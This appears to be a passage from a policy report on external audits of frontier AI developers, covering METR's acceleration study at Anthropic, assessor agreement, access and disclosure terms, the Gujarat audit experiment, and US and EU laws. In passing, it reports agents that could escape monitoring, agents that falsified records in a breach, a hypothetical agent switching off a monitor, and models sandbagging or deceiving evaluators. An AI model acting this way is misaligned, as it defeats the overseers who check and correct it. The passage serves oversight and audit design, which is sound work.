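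A reader could easily get a more dramatic answer by judging a different claim. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. In July, a note by a researcher at METR (2026) had instead estimated productivity from the amount of code. Under one standard economic model, researchers who used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code are $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8, times as productive as before. The note assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it. In any case, Anthropic's policy distinguishes doubling researchers' productivity from doubling the pace of progress.

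Based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Zvi quotes her comment alongside long extracts from the report. The dated documents show something less tidy than a dispute between an evaluator and a company.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Signs of acceleration, by a factor of less than 2 |
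| 2 November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's study | Progress about twice as fast, with wide uncertainty |
| 5 November | Statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish | Many of METR's conclusions "match my own" |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
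| 10 November | Anthropic's second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold |

Within days of METR's report, Anthropic had reached the same verdict as Cotra, but on different grounds. She thought the company had already crossed the line. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The system card and the second amendment do not contradict each other, because the card is about one model and the amendment is about the company's research as a whole.

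The documents do show a disagreement about the August report. In a separate review also published on 5 November, METR said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. That is less than 2, so the public statement was literally true, but few readers would have guessed how close to 2 the figure was. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not, so the main disagreement on that question was not between METR and Anthropic.

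Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. The filing of 10 November doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

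The error-cost threshold helps explain why a company might declare the line crossed on uncertain evidence. Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording its critical AI development work and searching it for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Starting a few months too early would cost money and take some staff time. Starting too late could leave nobody with a clear view of research increasingly done by AI. If starting too late is even three times as bad as starting too early, Anthropic should declare the line crossed once it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that it has been. Waiting for certainty also takes time, because benchmarks measure models only after the research behind them is finished. In its prospectus, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

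### How often assessors agree

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which separate assessors reach the same verdict on the same record. It can be measured by the percentage of records on which they agree, but this can overstate reliability when assessors approve nearly everything.

Suppose two assessors review the same 100 records and each approves 80. They both approve 70 and both refuse 10, so they agree on 80% of the records. This overall rate obscures weaker agreement on refusals. Each assessor refuses 20 records, and the other approves half of them.

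Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each assessor approved the same number of records but chose them at random. In the example, both would approve a record by chance 64% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.8$) and both would refuse it 4% of the time ($0.2 \times 0.2$), so $p_e$ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore $(0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

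Kappa depends on how many records the assessors approve. If each had approved only half the records and they had still agreed on 80%, kappa would have been 0.6. A figure from a field where almost everyone passes therefore can't be compared directly with one from a field where half fail. The basic version also gives every disagreement the same weight, so a clean opinion against a qualified one counts as much as a clean opinion against an adverse one. Researchers can use a weighted version to count more serious disagreements more heavily.

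Experts in other fields who judge complicated records often disagree. In 2010, Lutz Bornmann and colleagues combined 48 studies of journal peer review and found an average kappa of 0.17, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 2014, the organisers of the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and each rejected about half of those the other accepted. The comparison with auditing is rough, because a conference has limited places and its reviewers have to choose among decent papers, whereas every developer could in principle meet an auditor's criteria.

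Auditors did better in an experiment that the accounting researcher Robert Ashton published in 1974. He asked 63 auditors to rate the strength of a company's payroll controls in a series of cases, and the correlation between pairs of auditors' ratings averaged 0.70. But the task was narrow and familiar, and correlation doesn't show whether people set the same threshold for passing. If one auditor rates every company two points lower than another does, their ratings correlate perfectly, yet the stricter auditor may fail companies that the other passes.

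New York's hiring law offers a suggestive comparison for AI audits. The state comptroller's staff found far more potential problems than city officials had found at the same companies. This doesn't properly test reliability, because the city officials hadn't followed their own review method, and calculating a kappa would require both teams' verdicts on each company.

A proper test would give several teams the same records, including some in which the researchers had planted serious faults. Duplicate audits of real developers could provide some of the same information. Before the teams started, the researchers would have to fix the claim, the unit and how serious each kind of error would be. Otherwise they might blame poor judgement for disagreements like the one over the bug-fixing agent, where four competent people could each apply their own method consistently and reach four different verdicts.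 The planted faults are needed because teams can agree and still be wrong, as the organisations that wrote and endorsed the Nimrod safety case were.

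## What auditors may see, who pays them and what they may publish

The four assessors of the bug-fixing agent disagreed about a record that all of them could read. Outside assessors of AI companies rarely have such equal access. The developer usually chooses the assessors and decides which parts of the record they see and how much of their report the public can read.

Suppose a company has ten internal reports about an agent, eight reassuring and two alarming. If the company hands over only the eight, an honest assessor will probably approve the agent. If it hands over all ten, an assessor who hopes for more work from the company may call the two alarming reports minor. If the assessor describes them accurately but the company deletes the description before publication, the public never learns about them.

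Better access solves only part of this. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, published in September 2026 after leading AI companies had promised to let evaluators in, is about how to make sure the results are useful. An assessor with full access still has to choose what to examine. If a monitoring system consists of 400 files of code and the assessor reads 40, the statement "we had full access and found no serious flaws" is true but covers only those 40 files. Readers need to know what the assessor asked for, what the company supplied and what the assessor did with it.

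### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit could have found.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
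| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs, safety cases, records of past incidents and computing use, and interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, internal messages about safety, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Deception that relies on compromised monitoring, collusion or tampered hardware |
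| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independently selected teams, with inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Auditors' methods change with their access. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests, read what the company gives them and interview a few key staff. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, check whether a model deliberately underperforms on tests, and confirm that the model they examined is the one in service. At AAL-3, they review major decisions as the company makes them. At AAL-4, they would also take apart samples of computer hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power.

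In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment soon, and they called both dates uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimated very roughly that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels.

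The scale is useful mainly for showing readers what an audit must have taken on trust. Even an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. But a level describes what an auditor had the opportunity to examine, and a careless auditor may not examine it well. A high level also doesn't guarantee that readers will see the evidence the auditor saw.

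AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations, a more modest aim than that of the assurance levels. SecureBio had access to Astra for far less time than the standard recommends. A shared minimum helps evaluators negotiate, because refusing poor terms looks less eccentric. But a developer can still go to an evaluator who hasn't adopted the standard.

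### Three arrangements in 2026

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried several ways of giving outside assessors access. The table compares the pilot at OpenAI, the most extensive arrangement at Anthropic, and the best documented of OpenAI's November agreements.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November |
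|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | One researcher from each organisation | Six METR employees | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and pre-approved staff |
| Publication | A broad summary only | No company veto over findings | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
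| Redactions | The researchers could not independently disclose them | Narrow categories, which METR can challenge in public | Confidential information, including evidence. Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

In the pilot, OpenAI's staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers' company laptops never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several ways in which agents could have escaped monitoring or security limits. OpenAI received all 61 pages of their report and said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The public therefore has independent evidence that the flaws existed in July, but not that they have been fixed.

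Publication was also the hardest part of the negotiations at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the agency had reported days before the 15 October announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The terms Anthropic announced the next day were considerably better than those of the summer pilot. They exclude customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture from METR's access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic also encourages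 its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is working with Anthropic on a partnership that would cover model evaluations and adversarial testing. Anthropic says all its partnerships except the one with METR are at an early stage.

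The need for approval makes the lowest tier hard for outsiders to interpret. If Anthropic commissioned ten such reviews and seven appeared, outsiders could not tell whether the other three were late or unfavourable. Announcing every review while it is under way, as Anthropic did with SecureBio's, at least lets readers notice if the results never appear.

OpenAI's November agreements divide the work by subject. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes Transluce's task as finding gaps in the alignment evaluations OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. Even if METR does excellent work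 there, it could learn little about OpenAI's other models. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of letting an audit of one system create false confidence about the rest.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

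Suppose three of a company's 200 researchers know about a serious incident that was never logged, and the company approves 20 researchers for interviews. Even if it picked the 20 at random, there would be a 73% chance that none of the three was among them. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, which helps when an assessor already knows whom to ask for.

### How disclosure terms limit Apollo's conclusions

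Under Apollo's disclosure rules, which Zvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rules affect Apollo's four claims about subversion unequally because they rely on different evidence. Apollo can examine training data and records of OpenAI's interventions to find out whether training rewarded subversion. It can run its own experiments to see whether strong tests elicit subversion and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

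The remaining claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Employees may know things about this that the logs don't contain. But Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that an agent switched off a monitor in September and that the team fixed the problem without writing it up. If Apollo finds traces of this in other records, it can publish the finding. If it finds none and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusion. Apollo could no longer honestly support the claim, but its readers wouldn't know whether OpenAI had held back a serious incident or the engineer had misremembered a routine test.

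The rule has a reasonable purpose. Employees can be wrong or hold grudges, and an auditor shouldn't publish gossip. A formal attestation also makes the company answerable for what it says. But the company under assessment decides whether to provide one. Brundage and colleagues think that when a company refuses access without good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, that is, count the refusal against the company. Apollo could treat refused attestations the same way. It could also publish how many it requested and how many OpenAI declined, without revealing any secrets.

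### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. In early October, three former OpenAI researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that the company had fired them under a pretext. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they believed OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

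Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that the company told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing.

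OpenAI rejects this account. It said its investigation had confirmed that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators.

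Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but the company signed a new agreement with METR the following month. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its remaining staff saw colleagues who had worked closely with outside investigators lose their jobs in a dispute about information. If an assessor later interviews 20 people at the company and hears no complaints, that is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than it would have been before the dismissals. The rule that brings OpenAI into conversations with unapproved employees weakens it further, because someone with a complaint may not want their employer to know.

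### Who chooses and pays the auditor

NPR's report on AI evaluators describes their relations with AI companies as lopsided, with potential conflicts of interest. The usual worry is that auditors will go easy on clients who pay them. METR avoids this by relying on donations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access to their models. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so losing one developer's goodwill would be very unlikely to bankrupt it.

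But METR can't do its work without access, which developers control, so an evaluator can feel pressure from developers even if it takes no money from them. Concern about future invitations had already influenced some of the drafting of the outside report on the Hugging Face breach, and two of its three authors worked for METR.

Evaluators can resist pressure to give favourable verdicts. METR used non-public material from Anthropic for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and still published an unfavourable verdict. Anthropic expanded METR's access five months later. The precedent is encouraging, but a smaller evaluator with one main client might not risk publishing such a verdict.

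Goodfire's role at OpenAI is harder to classify. OpenAI says that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, and Zvi thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also mentions a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Help with debugging may well make a model safer, but the public shouldn't mistake it for an independent opinion. Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce should state in their reports what OpenAI pays them, if anything.

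Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry, and work under standard terms that stop developers from choosing auditors for a favorable verdict. For AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no stake in the company and to avoid financial or operational dependence on it. Avoiding operational dependence is difficult for a team that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's hardware.

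Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change these rules for a randomly chosen group out of 473 plants.

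For plants in the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the sites ("back-checks"). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where a dishonest auditor would put them. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Their more accurate reporting also led the plants they audited to cut pollution.

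Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison between plants that happened to have strict or lenient auditors. But the researchers changed several rules together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment, back-checks or any other single change. A government that adopted only central payment might see much less improvement.

The results apply best to the parts of an AI audit that a second team can repeat. Suppose an assessor runs 200 tests on a model and falsifies 20 of the results. A second team that repeats 20 of the tests, chosen at random, has about an 89% chance of picking at least one with a false result. Because a model's answers vary, the second team would need to repeat each test often enough to tell a false report from ordinary variation. The second team could also check a random sample of the assessor's log searches.

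Much of an AI verdict is harder to check this way, because many claims about how a model behaves lack both the agreed instrument and the legal limit that the engineers in Gujarat had. A second team could disagree with Apollo about whether some behaviour counted as subversion without either team being dishonest.

Random assignment also works best with many interchangeable auditors. Frontier AI has only a few qualified organisations, and their skills differ. Goodfire, for example, would be a poor choice to judge a model's knowledge of viruses. A central body could assign auditors at random within each speciality, or at least take the choice away from the developer, but it would need someone with authority over developers. Gujarat had a regulator to do this, whereas the embedded assessments of 2026 relied on voluntary promises.

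Money seems a smaller obstacle. Even if the estimates by Brundage and colleagues are several times too low, a few frontier developers could easily pay for a central fund.

### The developers' case for confidentiality

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what assessors see and publish. Evaluators may work for several competing companies, and even an honest evaluator could carry ideas from one to another. A description of how agents can avoid a monitor might help attackers or end up in a later model's training data. Some material belongs to customers or is legally privileged.

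Each organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another place from which they can be stolen, and attackers have already targeted METR. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

In a post quoted by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's study of its research pace. He argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up the company's research would help competitors and show others how to speed up their own, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. The argument is plausible, and someone with no stake in Anthropic could make it, but Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it was deciding what to hide in a report about itself.

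Some redactions do more damage than others. Sato, who works at METR, said the redactions in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions. His description of the missing material and this assurance gave readers a reasonable basis for trust. In METR's study of Anthropic, by contrast, the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

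Secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a computer that even its operator can't inspect, could reduce the conflict by running an evaluator's secret questions on a developer's secret model without showing either to the other side. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested such a method, though only on small systems that were not in service. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a Google DeepMind pilot that also uses cryptographically secure environments (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). These methods suit tests with fixed questions, but they are much less help to an investigator who needs to read an incident report and then ask an engineer why nobody stopped the run.

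For that kind of evidence, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive the full report and could inspect the audit itself. Such a body could have checked whether the hidden data supported METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress without showing competitors how Anthropic had made that progress.

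## What current laws and standards require as evidence

Legal power over AI developers is new and mostly weaker than the power Gujarat's regulator had over the state's factories. Under current rules, an assessor usually has to decide either whether a developer followed its own safety framework (its written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks) or whether the risk from its model is acceptable.

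In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework promises extra filters for any model that scores above 80% on a virology exam. A new model scores 76%, so the safety committee records the score and approves a release without the filters. Outside researchers then test whether beginners can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. With only the internet, 2 out of 40 (5%) produce a plan that experts consider workable. With the model's help, 14 out of 40 (35%) do. The developer has followed its framework and published every document the law requires, but few people would call that increase acceptable.

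| Instrument | Who it covers | What the assessor judges, and against what | Required evidence | Who assesses | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | The company, against its own framework | Published framework, a report with each new model, incident reports | State officials, with no required audit | January 2026 |
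| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers | The company, against its own framework | Similar disclosures and incident reports | State officials, with no required audit | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | The company, against the law and its own framework | Similar disclosures, plus an annual audit report | An independent auditor | January 2027, with the framework and audit from January 2028 |
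| California SB 813 | Auditors who want a state designation | The auditor, against criteria the state has yet to write | The auditor's qualifications, methods and metrics | A state agency | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers or conducts a covered AI audit | The auditor, against rules on conduct and independence | Registration details and a signed report for each audit | A state agency | January 2029 |
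| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | The company's controls, against whether they operate "as intended" | Internal checks and an outside assessment | An auditor or evaluator who works with the company | September 2026, voluntary |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the Code covers only signatories) | The model and the company, against legal duties and risk criteria the developer must justify | Model evaluations, attack tests, a risk report, incident reports | The developer, outside evaluators in many cases, and the European Commission | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |

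### State laws built on the developer's framework

California's SB 53, as signed (GovBuddy, 2025), applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from using models internally. The law doesn't set the capability thresholds itself, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

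The phrase "comply with" still matters because it makes a voluntary promise a legal duty. The invented developer complied, since its model scored 76%. If the model had scored 83% and the company had released it without the promised filters, California's Attorney General could have sought a penalty.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose the company had announced that its model gave beginners no meaningful help. It would probably have a defence if it had good reason to trust the exam and nobody had yet run the trial with beginners, but probably not if its own staff had already run such a trial and got the same results. Officials can use this rule to examine the evidence behind a company's public claims, but they have less to examine when the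 company claims little.

Incident reports give officials operational evidence, but SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

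The Hugging Face breach caused no reported deaths or injuries, so the most plausible ground for having to report a similar event would be deception. Some of the agents had falsified parts of their records. Lawyers could still argue about whether this was meant to defeat OpenAI's monitoring and whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many near misses that would interest an incident investigator would not have to be reported to the state.

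New York came closer to regulating the risk itself. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under that version, the trial with beginners could have been evidence against the hypothetical developer even though the developer had followed its framework. The amended act dropped the ban. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, groups the amended act with SB 53 as laws that generally require developers to assess and disclose their risks.

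### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois largely copied this approach but added a requirement for an independent audit. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The developer may pay for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, but the developer may restrict note-taking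 and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks and disclosures. It must also describe material deviations, assess internal controls in detail and explain the auditor's methods. A good auditor could find that a safety committee never met, or that the developer released a different model from the one it tested.

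The hypothetical developer would probably pass the audit. Its auditor could confirm the score of 76%, find the committee's minutes and trace the release to the approved version. The law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether 80% was a sensible threshold, or whether the exam measured how much help a beginner could get. The recommendations the auditor must make are about improving compliance. An auditor who noticed that the threshold was weak could mention it, but the developer would still have substantially complied.

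The law requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't specify whether they must provide limited or reasonable assurance, so the amount of work behind an audit could vary widely. A vague framework could also be hard to audit. For example, no auditor can reliably test a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards to higher-risk models", because the developer can call almost any safeguard appropriate. An auditor who insists on suitable criteria should report that the promise can't be tested, which might embarrass the company into writing a clearer one.

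The ban on financial interests doesn't fully settle whether an auditor is independent. Desai points out that a firm that helped design a company's controls may not judge them objectively. The Illinois law doesn't expressly exclude such a firm, but auditing standards may, and the audit report must explain how the auditor managed conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the law allows redactions there too. The law also exempts from public records requests any unredacted copies that officials hold, so lawmakers apparently expected the state to obtain some. If the state usually doesn't obtain them, officials will have little way to check whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding.

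The audit doesn't directly cover the developer's duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different section. The auditor would still examine the framework's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents.

Latham & Watkins report penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just reaches the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and the publicity from a bad audit could easily cost more.

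### California's rules for auditors

California's two newer laws regulate auditors but don't add a duty for developers to hire them. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, along with evidence of their competence.

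A designated organisation could reject the virology exam and propose a trial with beginners, which could be a much better test of the invented developer's model. But SB 813 explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire a designated organisation, so a company that expects an unfavourable result can choose not to.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have given developers a stronger incentive, civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. The signed law says only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. If a developer showed the court a favourable audit, the injured person could still argue that the auditor had used the wrong test.

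AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the state, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 also uses the term "covered AI audit", for an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid relationships that could impair their objectivity, and they can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register.

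A registered auditor has accepted certain rules, and the public has somewhere to report its misconduct. Registration doesn't show that the auditor used a good test for biological risk. An auditor could obey every rule on independence and correctly report that the hypothetical developer had followed its framework, even if that framework was poor.

### The White House Accord

The six signatories of the White House Accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of controls and audits they accepted. Each company agreed to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check the controls, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and designate an independent board committee to receive the reports.

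The external assessor checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This requires operational evidence, but a monitor that catches half of all dangerous requests is operating as intended if the company meant it to catch half. Similarly, the hypothetical developer never intended to put filters on a model that scored 76%, so the lack of filters would not be a failure.

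One promise depends less on the company's own settings. Signatories agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", so an incident like the Hugging Face breach would count against a company even if every approval was in order. The assessor's task, however, is to report on the controls, and the Accord doesn't specify how many attempts to break in would be enough to judge them.

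Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet to set standards and best practices. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of the terms of the White House meeting as "police yourselves". The signatories did acknowledge that it might later make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations.

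### The EU AI Act and the Code of Practice

The European Union regulates both the developer's process and the risk from its model. The AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois. The Commission can also designate models below the EU threshold.

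Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and document those tests. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market got until August 2027. The Commission could enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

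The EU AI Act doesn't specify how many tests are enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from developers, civil society and others, is more specific. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to define risk tiers based partly on a model's capabilities, explain why the tiers are suitable and include a safety margin for uncertainty. They can proceed only if they conclude that the systemic risks are acceptable. They must then give the Commission's AI Office a report justifying that conclusion, including the conditions under which it would no longer be true.

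The Code also requires signatories to try to bring out the model's full capabilities during evaluations, matching what a realistic attacker could do, and to account for the possibility that the model behaves deceptively during tests. Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, and the independent evaluators need adequate access, information and time. A signatory is exempt from using independent evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

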